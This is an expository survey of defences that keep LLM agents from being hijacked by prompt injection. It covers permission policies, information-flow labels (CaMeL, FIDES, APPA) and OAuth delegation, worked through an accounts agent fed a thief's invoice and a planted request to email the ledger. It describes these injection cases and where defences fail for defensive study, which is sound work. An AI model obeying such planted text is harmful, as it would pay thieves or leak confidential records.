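### Least privilege for a program that chooses its own requests

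The usual way to limit a confused deputy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Organisations often apply it through role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a role, such as accounts clerk, and assigns people or programs to it. Attribute-based access control allows or refuses each request based on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances, so a rule might let managers approve payments below £5,000 during working hours.

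*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) argues that these methods all assume that trusted code has fixed the set of possible requests. A role can safely include permission to send email if the payroll program holding that role only ever sends payslips, but an agent in the same role decides what to send.

The permissions a task requires are hard to define because they depend on how the agent carries it out. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an agent writing a report from approved records could process them locally or send them to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still excessive, because the first plan would achieve the same goal without disclosing the records. Somebody therefore has to judge the plan as well as each call within it. Zhou and Zhang note that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the task, since the agent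 may discover what it needs only after starting work.

Wei and Xiong propose defining authority as the set of effects permitted for one task: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. A permission to send email does not specify which email. They also show how a restriction can be lost before it reaches the tool. A policy might allow the agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the credential issued under it might allow sending mail in general, and the mail server might check only that the credential is valid. Every check would pass, but none would ensure that the summary goes only to Alice.

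Neither survey found a complete solution. Zhou and Zhang divide recent work into four families, each with its own weak point:

- Methods for writing policies depend on the rules expressing what people actually meant.
- Methods for identity and delegation depend on a trustworthy source of identities and a correct reading of what the user granted.
- Methods that check actions depend on knowing what each tool really does.
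- Methods that control information flow depend on accurate labels.

Wei and Xiong mapped 55 systems onto their five-part model and found good partial solutions, but none that covered all five parts. They have not measured the model in operation.

### One payment through a policy engine

Many agents lack a basic check on what a tool call contains. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none, by default, checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration, LangChain's standard code ran a correctly formatted call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, without checking whether the account was valid.

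Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a verified list. It also enforces spending limits, which are easy to get wrong. An early version let through the special value "not a number" because a simple check for values above the limit does not catch it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a more elaborate engine, with a sample rule for a tool called send_money. Suppose the manager asks the accounts agent to pay invoice 210, and the model proposes sending £900 to the supplier's account on file. The engine makes seven checks in order:

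1. The engine has not isolated the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
2. The policy covers send_money.
3. The payee's account number appears in a trusted source. The company has marked the suppliers' file as trusted and the text of invoices as untrusted.
4. The purpose that the model declares, "pay_bill", is on the list for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and other anomalies, is at least 0.8.
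6. The agent already holds permission to check the account balance, which the rule makes a prerequisite.
7. The payment permission would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

If every check succeeds, the engine signs a token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway verifies the token before the payment goes out.

If the model proposes the thief's account number, the request fails at the third check, because the number appears only in the invoice. The engine does not need to recognise the invoice as an attack. The fourth check would not stop the request, because a model misled by the invoice would also declare the purpose as "pay_bill".

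The third check is limited too, because as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it, it tests only whether a trusted source contains the number, not whether the number belongs to this supplier. A dishonest supplier already on file might therefore divert another supplier's payment. The token is less specific than the capability in Hardy's solution, since its fields identify the agent, the action and the bank account's transfers, but not the payee.

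The trust score could also give outsiders a way to stop legitimate payments. With the paper's default settings, an agent starts at 0.8 and one refusal lowers its score to 0.56. If the company combined those settings with the sample rule, a single fake invoice could leave the agent unable to pay anyone until it had completed 79 normal calls.

On AgentDojo, the engine cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the people who wrote the policy had not marked an argument as sensitive or a field as untrusted, and others aimed only to change the agent's written answer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the engine.

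### When a model writes the policy

Someone would have to write a great many of these rules for an agent that accepts any request. A model could write them for each task, but Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should come from a model, because the text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the policy.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model write the policy but limit how it can change. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions on its arguments, and ordinary code applies the rules to every call. A model writes the first policy after seeing only the user's request and the list of tools. It can propose changes as the agent gathers information. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

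A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one did not. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes allowing three more tools, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if this instruction leads the policy model to propose allowing the agent to send email, the solver identifies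 the change as an expansion, which requires approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. In these tests, the system approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it read anything an attacker could change. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so reviewing them would take little work.

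The guarantee limits how many things an agent may do but does not ensure that they are the right things. Suppose the first policy lets the accounts agent pay any account, because the manager's request mentions no account numbers. The agent reads the thief's invoice, and the policy model narrows the rule to the account printed on it. Progent defines this as a safe change, so it takes effect without approval. The policy now allows payment to the thief but not to the real supplier, and correcting it would count as an expansion.

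Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the least privilege needed for the user's task. The account-number case can be such an attack, because the task requires a payment and the policy model needs a source that identifies the payee.

### When a model describes the call

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, keep the rules fixed and use a model only to describe each proposed call. The model answers five questions by choosing from set values, and an ordered list of nine rules turns the answers into a decision. In their main example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While checking her transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send the money to Eve. The model's answers for the two possible transfers differ in one row:

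| Question | Transfer to Eve | Refund to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true | true |
| Is the user's goal clear? | clear | clear |
| How risky is the action? | high | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct | direct |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | misaligned | aligned |

The fourth rule refuses any call whose arguments are misaligned, so the transfer to Eve fails. The refund triggers none of the refusal rules and reaches the eighth rule, which allows a call if the goal is clear and the tool is necessary. The agent also receives the reason for a refusal, which helps it find an acceptable way to finish the task.

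Ma and colleagues tested this on 7,545 attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With the open model Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate fell from 26.49% to zero. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1%, which was still higher than the 42.2% completed with CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from. Most of the loss was on AgentDyn, where outside instructions are sometimes useful. Completion rates there fell from 45–69%, depending on the type of task, to 9–19%. The same problem would probably arise in the genuine-email case. The model is told to treat everything a tool returns as untrusted evidence, so an order from the finance director to hold a payment would appear to conflict with the manager's request to make it.

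The fixed rules did not make decisions fully repeatable. The researchers submitted each of 50 proposed calls to another model, MiniMax-M2.7, 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same in every run for only 6% of the calls. The final decision stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% when the model decided directly whether to allow the call. With the rules, the other 58% were allowed in some runs but not in others.

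MetaPermit still relies on interpretation, but moves it into the attributes. The rules can't distinguish Bob from Eve, so they depend on the model's judgment of whether the arguments fit the request, and this judgment is critical in the account-number case. The model's instructions are to mark an argument as misaligned if it appears only in outside material and the user's request does not need it. But paying an invoice does need an account number, so a model following these instructions could reasonably mark the thief's number as aligned, and the rules would then allow the payment.

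Moving the interpretation is still useful because every refusal has a recorded reason and an attacker has to get the model to give a full set of acceptable answers. Ma and colleagues supplied 95 malicious calls directly and told the model which answers would get them through. The model changed its answer about risk in 16.8% of cases, but the rules allowed none of the calls.

The same test casts doubt on one of the paper's claims. Ma and colleagues write that outside text cannot affect the first two answers because they concern only the user's request. However, one model produces all five answers together after reading the tool results, and those two answers changed in the attacker's favour in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Random variation may explain some of the changes, but a developer who wanted the separation to hold would have to ask those two questions in a separate call that contained no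 outside text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "architectural rather than semantic", meaning that the same answers always lead to the same decision, but nothing ensures that the answers are correct.

### Nominal settings and actual authority

A rule about one tool restricts an agent only if no other tool produces the same effect. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, therefore measure what a system can bring about by any route. They drew up 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and worked out which groups of principals could achieve each one. A group counts only if it needs every member. They then calculate three measures:

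- System Authority is the fraction of outcomes that the system can achieve at all.
- Authority Separation is the smallest number of principals who must take part, averaged over the achievable outcomes. A value of 1 means that one principal can achieve any of them alone.
- Principal Authority is calculated separately for each principal. It gives the principal 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, ½ if it needs one partner, ⅓ if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute, and then averages these over all 599 outcomes.

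Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of three agents that write and run code: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. These are some of the results:

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan | 537 | 1.000 |
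| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, plan | 76 | not given here |

Turning on full access in Codex makes only two new outcomes possible, but it lets the assistant achieve every outcome without the user. With approvals on, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and needs the user for another 279, so its Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. With full access, it can achieve all 599 alone, and its Principal Authority rises to 1.

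OpenCode's plan setting blocks the agent's ordinary file-editing tool but allows the same outcomes as the build setting, because the agent can still run system commands and delegate to other agents. Gemini's plan setting rules out most outcomes because it removes the agent's access to system commands.

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. In Codex, an assistant that the main one starts has the same authority and can use it independently. Gemini's model review adds a check because most outcomes then require the reviewing model to take part.

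The results apply to particular versions of these products, and Chen and colleagues count every outcome equally, however harmful. They also count a reviewer as a separate principal even if it approves everything, and note that people accept most permission prompts. The measures record only who must take part in an action, so an assistant that can delete a file on its own scores the same whether it is carrying out its user's wishes or a stranger's.

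A company could use the method to check its rules. Suppose the company stops the accounts agent from emailing the ledger, but the agent can also save files to a folder that suppliers can open. The agent can still bring about the outcome "a supplier has the ledger" without anyone's help.

### What permissions settle for the accounts agent

In the account-number case, permissions can stop the theft if the payment tool accepts only a reference to an approved invoice. Even if the model treats the thief's invoice as genuine, it cannot specify another account, so the money goes to the one on file. The thief would have to persuade a person to change the supplier's details or register a new supplier. The company has to protect those two steps, as it did before it used an agent.

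The command case is harder. If the extra line is an instruction to send the ledger to an unfamiliar address, a rule that limits recipients to known contacts will block it. But the agent has to answer suppliers' questions, so suppliers' addresses must be on the list. When a supplier asks for the ledger in a reply, the tool and the recipient are both permitted, and only the content is wrong. An email service can recognise the ledger file as an attachment, but it is much less likely to detect a few customers' balances that the model has copied or summarised in the body of a message.

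The company could let the agent send suppliers only templated messages, such as "We have received invoice 210 and will pay it on Friday", with software filling in the number and date. That would prevent the leak by email, but a person would have to answer every question the templates did not cover. To let the agent write freely and still protect the ledger, the company would need to know which parts of a message came from the ledger.

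## Can tracking where data came from keep untrusted text from directing actions?

Information-flow control is the standard method for tracking ledger data into a message. The system labels each piece of data, copies the label onto anything a program computes from that data, and checks the label before the result leaves the company or takes effect. Researchers developed the method in the 1970s, mainly to protect military secrets. Labels can also record how far to trust data, so they might stop a supplier's text from directing an agent's actions.

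### Labels for secrecy and for trust

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice. This is an ordering in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

For secrecy, a label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels keeps only the people in both sets. Suppose only the director and the manager may read the ledger, and a supplier called Hartley has emailed them a question. All three may read the question, but only the director and the manager may read a reply that draws on both the question and the ledger. The email service therefore blocks the reply from going to Hartley, without having to recognise a customer's balance in the text. It would also block a harmless reply that took a payment date from the ledger,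 unless someone had decided to release dates.

Kenneth Biba applied similar rules to integrity, the trustworthiness of data. Under Biba's strict policy, a high-integrity process may not read low-integrity data, and a low-integrity process may not write to high-integrity data. A looser version lets a process read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, combining the two gives untrusted. The strict policy would prevent an agent that makes payments from opening a supplier's invoice. The looser one would let it open the invoice but not make a payment afterwards.

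Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave an exact standard for such systems, called noninterference, in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. One could test integrity this way by running the accounts agent twice with the same request but different invoices. If the agent met the standard, it would make identical payments both times, so it could never take an amount from an invoice.

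Noninterference is also too strict a standard for secrecy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free. The user wants this, but it violates noninterference because a stranger receives information that depends on private data.

Practical systems therefore need exceptions. Endorsement is a decision to treat low-trust data as trusted for a stated purpose. Declassification is the equivalent for secrecy, a decision to let someone see data that its label would otherwise keep from them.

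### One document taints everything after it

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each variable separately, so an untrusted note on an invoice does not affect the label of the amount if no code combines them. In a language model, any word of the output may depend on any word of the context, so the safe default is to give the output the join of every label in the context. Once the agent has read one supplier's email, everything it produces is labelled untrusted, or "tainted", including a tool call that it would have made anyway.

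Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a basic GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo without attacks. When they added labels and a policy that refused most consequential actions in an untrusted context, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. It hardly changed in travel, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing.

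A system could use narrower labels if it knew which documents had influenced an output, but the methods for estimating that influence are unreliable. The main alternative is to choose the actions before reading anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs of this kind. In the simplest, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss first commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss at a known address. Planted text in the calendar cannot add a step or change the address, but it can still alter the email's contents.

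An agent has to give up its ability to send messages before it reads untrusted text. Dongol compares three agents that give it up at different points. The first does so after reading an untrusted email and then a secret, which leaves time for an instruction planted in the email to make it send the secret out. The second does so after reading the email but before reading the secret, and can still leak private data left in its memory from an earlier session. Only the third, which gives up sending before it opens the email, is safe.

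Dongol generalises this with a standard called relative security, which compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one. Dongol proves that any planned agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool that an injection could call when it first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages. It also covers only leaks, so it does not apply to a payment to a thief that reveals nothing. The restriction would also prevent an agent from paying an invoice if opening the invoice made it lose its payment tool.

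### An invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent keep its tools by separating the model that plans from the model that reads, a two-model design Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. Separation alone does not stop an attacker from supplying a false value to a correctly chosen tool, so CaMeL also labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail.

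Suppose the manager types "pay Hartley's invoice 210", which a person has already approved for £900. The planning model might write this program:

```
email   = find_email("Hartley", "invoice 210")
amount  = ask_isolated_model("What is the amount due?", email, number)
account = account_on_file("Hartley")
pay(account, amount)
```

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the manager's request and the list of tools. It never sees the email.
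2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It labels the email with its source (an outside sender) and the people who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to an isolated model, which has no tools and has to answer with a number. The model answers 900, and the interpreter labels that number as coming from the email.
4. The interpreter fetches Hartley's account number from the suppliers' file, which the company has marked as trusted.
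5. Before paying, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The function returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
6. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter pays.

In the command case, only the isolated model reads the line containing the request for the ledger. That model cannot send email, and no step in the program sends email. The line can at most cause a wrong answer about the amount.

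In the account-number case, the program above pays the account on file and ignores the thief's number. The planning model might instead have written a third line that extracts the account number from the email. The interpreter would then label that number as untrusted, and a policy that accepts only accounts from the suppliers' file would block the payment, even if neither model detected anything suspicious.

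However, the policy can be too strict. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount is tainted. It would block even the correct payment to Hartley, because the £900 came from the invoice. The company needs a separate rule for each argument, so that an invoice can still supply the amount.

CaMeL checks each call as it arrives, so it can refuse a payment only after running all the steps before it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. A company could then require, for example, that every route through the program look up the approval before paying. If a route does not, the planning model receives a description of that route and tries to repair the program. The advance check could express 22 of the 28 policies taken from CaMeL. The other six depend partly on facts known only as the program runs,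 such as who can currently read a shared file.

### FIDES and APPA

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. To pay Hartley, the planner would fetch the email and ask an isolated model to put the amount into a second variable. It would then call the payment tool with the account on file and the second variable's name, and the software around the planner would fill in the amount. The planner's context stays trusted because it contains only the names of the variables that hold untrusted data, not the data itself.

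Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a document contains. The planner can open the variable and take on the taint, or it can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question and open only the answer. FIDES includes each value's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted "yes" where it would block an untrusted sentence. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework in May 2026.

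*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planner the policies so that it can plan around them. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a document before opening it. In the paper's example, an email contains a list of ten tasks. The agent can carry out all ten on its own if the user endorses the email first, but if it opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate actions.

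Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) focus in *APPA* on what an agent can do after a refusal. They prove that once an agent's context has become too untrusted for some action, no further reading can make that action permissible. Their system therefore responds to a refusal by listing possible remedies. The agent might complete a missing step, obtain a ruling that permits one exact call, or pass the data through an approved program that cleans it.

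The agent can also read untrusted material in a branch, a temporary copy of itself. For Hartley's invoice, the main agent would start a branch that must return one number. The branch opens the email, becomes tainted, returns 900 and disappears. APPA checks that the answer is a number, but a misled branch can return the wrong number. Whoever deploys the system decides whether such an answer counts as trusted. If it does, the main agent's context stays clean and the agent can pay the invoice.

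Before allowing a call, APPA also works out what the agent's label will be after it. Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate why with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single operation. A system that checked only the current label would allow the call, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

### What the protection costs

The researchers tested these systems with different models and tasks, so the rows of this table are not a ranking:

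| System | Model | Benchmark | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5 | AgentDojo | 51% | none attempted |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 41–59%, depending on the type of task | 0 |
| FIDES | GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 57.1% alone, 78.9% with approvals | 0 by design |
| Prudentia | GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.7% alone, 80.0% with approvals | 0 by design |
| APPA | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | AgentThreatBench | 64–77% | 0 of 720 |
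| APPA | the same three | Bench-Corp | 88–90% | 0 of 600 |

The CaMeL figure comes from Nikolaou and colleagues, who ran 97 tasks. CaMeL completed 49 and blocked 26, and the other 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted. There were no attacks, so all 26 blocked tasks were legitimate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a higher completion rate of 67%, but cites a paper on a different subject for it.

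The results showing zero successful attacks need some qualification. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any harmful call sent to them for approval. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current models resist its standard attacks without any defence, so a zero on that benchmark is now little evidence that a defence works. On AgentThreatBench, by contrast, between 40.0% and 69.2% of attacks succeeded against unguarded agents whose instructions encouraged them to follow embedded text.

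Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two versions of FIDES on Bench-Corp, their own set of office tasks. FIDES completed only 36–46% of the tasks, and 26–35% of attacks succeeded. However, the policies they gave it left out several rules that the tasks tested, such as exactly who may receive a document and which approvals must come first, so the comparison mostly shows that labels protect only what the policies cover.

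Better planning recovers much of the lost work. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed a person's help 7.3 times on average across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 41.3 for FIDES and 52.0 for an agent that asked before every consequential action. APPA's remedies had a similar benefit. GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35% without the lists of remedies. No attacks succeeded in either test.

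The extra computing is affordable when the task is paying invoices. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o cost between 1.5 and 3.3 cents per task with FIDES and between 3.9 and 6.3 cents with Prudentia, compared with about 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an agent that had labels but no hidden variables. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL's second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The computing APPA needs should grow with the number of branches, since each branch is another run of the model.

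Planning first is much harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner had to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and pages it could not see, so its programs averaged about 40 branching points, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The best version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

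Policies also become harder to write, because a click at the same coordinates might save a draft or send money, depending on what is on the screen. If the company's bank offered only a website, a policy could not simply compare the payee with the suppliers' file.

### Values that someone has to endorse

The suppliers' file protects payments to Hartley because Hartley is already in it. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, or an existing one really changes banks, the correct account number arrives from outside, so the payment can't be made unless an untrusted value fills the payee field. CaMeL, FIDES and APPA can all identify the number as untrusted, but none can determine whether it belongs to the supplier. Restricting the form of the value would not help, because a thief's account number has the same format as a genuine one. Someone has to check the number with the supplier and then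 endorse it.

The account on file went through the same process. At some point, a person took it from a letter or an invoice, may or may not have checked it, and typed it in. Every later payment that relies on the trusted label also relies on that person's decision, including any mistake they made.

Endorsing a whole document at once is riskier. A Prudentia user saves nine approvals by endorsing the email with ten tasks. But if the manager endorsed the thief's invoice so the agent could process it, both the amount and the account number would become trusted. Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent command for declassification because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation. Endorsement does too, since an invoice can be a good source for the amount owed but not for the account to pay.

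Approving one exact action is safer than approving whatever the agent does next. Dongol describes an agent that needs its user's approval before sending a reply. If the approval covers any next message, a planted instruction can make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval. If it covers only the exact reply, the private data is not sent, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the data matches the reply. In the account-number case, exact approval would still depend on the manager seeing the account number.

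### Orders that arrive as data

Strict labels can also block legitimate instructions, as in the genuine-email case. If the company labels all email from outside the agent's own conversation as untrusted, the director's order to hold a payment cannot direct any consequential action. CaMeL's planning model would not receive the order, so the program would contain no step for holding a payment unless the model had included one anyway.

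A better program would check for such orders before paying. It could give the isolated model any new emails from the director, ask whether they put the invoice on hold, and pay only if the answer was "no".

The answer decides whether the payment happens but is not one of the payment's arguments, a subtler problem that researchers call an implicit flow. If the interpreter checks only the arguments, an impostor whose email reached the isolated model could change the answer to "no" and release the money. If the interpreter also applies the answer's label to everything that depends on the answer, it will refuse to pay whenever the program has checked for a hold. Costa and colleagues chose a secrecy standard that covers direct flows but not implicit ones, because covering both would rule out too much useful work.

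The company can resolve this by letting emails that its mail system has authenticated as the director's determine whether a payment is held. It might even let unauthenticated emails pause a payment, though not release one. Both are endorsement rules, which allow text that arrived as data to direct an action for a particular purpose.

More detailed labels would support such rules but could not replace them. Costa and colleagues mention labels that list everyone who might have written a piece of data. A label naming only the director would distinguish the director's order from a supplier's, but it would not show that the director is authorized to hold payments.

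Labels record where data came from, and the rules for endorsement determine what authority it has. Wei and Xiong's results include a theorem that data cannot widen an agent's authority. The director's email can therefore stop a payment only if the company has already given the director that power and provided a way to use it.

### Who writes the rules

The three systems differ in who decides what to allow. In CaMeL, programmers write a policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. In Prudentia, the user endorses data during the task, when the planner decides to ask. In APPA, the deployer appoints authorities and limits what each may permit. An authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. If it is a model, its interpretation of the situation again grants authority,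 but only within the deployer's limits.

Any of these people may lack the right to make the decision. A programmer who lets invoices supply account numbers has changed the company's payment policy, perhaps without realising it. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 integrity model for commercial systems addresses a similar problem. It lets outside data into trusted records only through certified procedures, and the person who certifies a procedure may not also run it. In the accounts example, the director could approve the rule for new bank details, a programmer could implement it, and the manager could use it but not change it.

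Labels do not help when a request is vague. "Clear the backlog" comes from the manager, so it is trusted, and so is the program the planner writes from it. If the planner interprets the phrase to include closing old entries, the interpreter will treat the decision to close them as trusted.

A defender of these systems could accept all this and still argue that they make the problem much smaller. In an ordinary agent, any sentence in any email might direct any tool, and nobody can list the ways that could happen. With labels, untrusted text can direct an action only where a rule or a person has allowed it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that whenever their system makes an exception to its rules on trust or secrecy, the log contains an explicit ruling for that exact call. An auditor can read those rulings, and a company can test its rules before an attack.

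The reply is convincing for the accounts agent, whose work is repetitive. The company needs four rules, covering amounts, new bank details, holds and the release of parts of the ledger, and the director could review them all in an afternoon. The reply is less convincing for a general assistant that receives a different kind of request every hour, because someone has to keep making new endorsements. If that person endorses whole documents to save time, every value in them gets through, and the log will record only that the person clicked to endorse them.

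## Do identity and delegation standards carry a person's authority through a chain of agents?

So far one agent has done all of the company's accounts work. The company could instead have the accounts agent check invoices and a second program, the payment agent, make the payments. The payment service would then receive requests from a program that the accounts manager has never instructed, and it would need a way to determine on whose authority they were made.

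The easiest way to connect an agent to a service is to let it log in as its user. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of a web page that tricks such an agent into exporting a customer list. The security log shows an employee making a permitted export, and no field records that a program did it. The alternative is delegation, in which the service receives the identities of both the person and the agent.

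### What a token contains

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act on a person's behalf without that person's password. The person logs in to an authorisation server and approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "payments:create". The server then issues an access token, which the program sends with each request. A token can also include its audience (the service it is for) and an expiry time.

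A basic token works for anyone who holds it. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the program has to prove that it holds the key each time it uses the token. Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key.

The authorisation server must also identify the program contacting it. SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, gives each running program its own short-lived certificate. The issuing software first checks facts about the program and the machine it runs on. The accounts agent's certificate stays the same whether its model has just read the manager's request or a swindler's invoice.

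A program that passes work to another can trade its token for a new one through token exchange, which the standard RFC 8693 has defined since 2020. The new token can name the person in a field called "sub" and the program acting for them in a field called "act". If the work passes through several programs, the earlier ones appear in a nested list.

Some credentials let their holder narrow them without going back to the server. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, consider two of these, macaroons and Biscuit, a natural fit for chains of delegation. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that computes a signature from a key and a message and that nobody can run backwards. The issuer computes the first signature, s₀, from a secret key. Each holder can then add a restriction:

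s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payments only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice 210 only")

The holder passes on s₂ and the text of both restrictions, but keeps s₀ and s₁. The recipient can add a third restriction but can't remove the second, because that would require s₁. The issuer, who knows the secret key, can recompute the whole series to check the final signature. Engineers call this way of narrowing authority "attenuation".

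### One payment from manager to payment service

Suppose the company uses OAuth, SPIFFE and token exchange together. A payment might go through these steps:

1. At nine o'clock the manager logs in and allows the accounts agent to read the ledger and make payments until the evening. The authorisation server issues a token that names them both.
2. At two o'clock the accounts agent selects invoice 210, for £900. It sends its token to the server, proves its identity with its SPIFFE certificate, and requests a token for the payment agent.
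3. The server checks that the accounts agent may delegate to the payment agent, and issues a token that covers only payments and lasts five minutes.
4. The payment agent sends the payment request with this token and proves that it holds the matching key.
5. The payment service checks the token and pays.

The second token contains these fields:

| Field | Value | What the payment service can conclude |
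|---|---|---|
| sub | accounts manager | The authority comes from the manager |
| act | payment agent, with the accounts agent nested inside | The payment agent is acting now, and the accounts agent came before it |
| aud | payment service | The token is meant for this service |
| scope | payments:create | The payment agent may make payments |
| exp | 14:05 | The permission is still current |
| cnf | fingerprint of the payment agent's key | A stolen copy would not work without the key |

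Under RFC 8693, services base their decisions on the person and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors are only informational, so they are mainly useful to investigators.

The token establishes that the payment agent holds a permission that started with the manager. It plays the same role as the signed certificate in Abadi and colleagues' "speaks for" logic. It does not establish that the manager asked for this payment, because the manager approved the scopes at nine and the accounts agent chose the invoice at two. The token would be the same whether the manager had named invoice 210, the agent had inferred it from "clear the backlog", or a sentence in a supplier's email had led the agent to pay it.

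A more detailed token helps only if the details come from a reliable source. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows a token to specify one payment, including the amount and the payee. In the account-number case, the accounts agent might copy the payee from the thief's invoice into its request for the token. The payment service would then have signed permission to pay the thief. The company could prevent this by having the authorisation server take the amount from the manager's recorded approval in the accounts system and the payee from the suppliers' file, instead of relying on the agent for either.

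In the command case, dividing the work between agents gives some protection. If a supplier's text misleads the payment agent, that agent still can't read the ledger, because its token doesn't allow it. But the accounts agent needs to read the ledger to check invoices, and if it can also send email, its token permits every step of the theft.

The finance director's genuine email holding a payment reaches the agent as text. The director never logs in, so no token names them. If the agent puts the payment on hold, it uses a token that names the manager, and the log records the director's decision as the manager's. To avoid this, the director would have to record the hold in a system that identifies the logged-in user.

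### Are these old problems?

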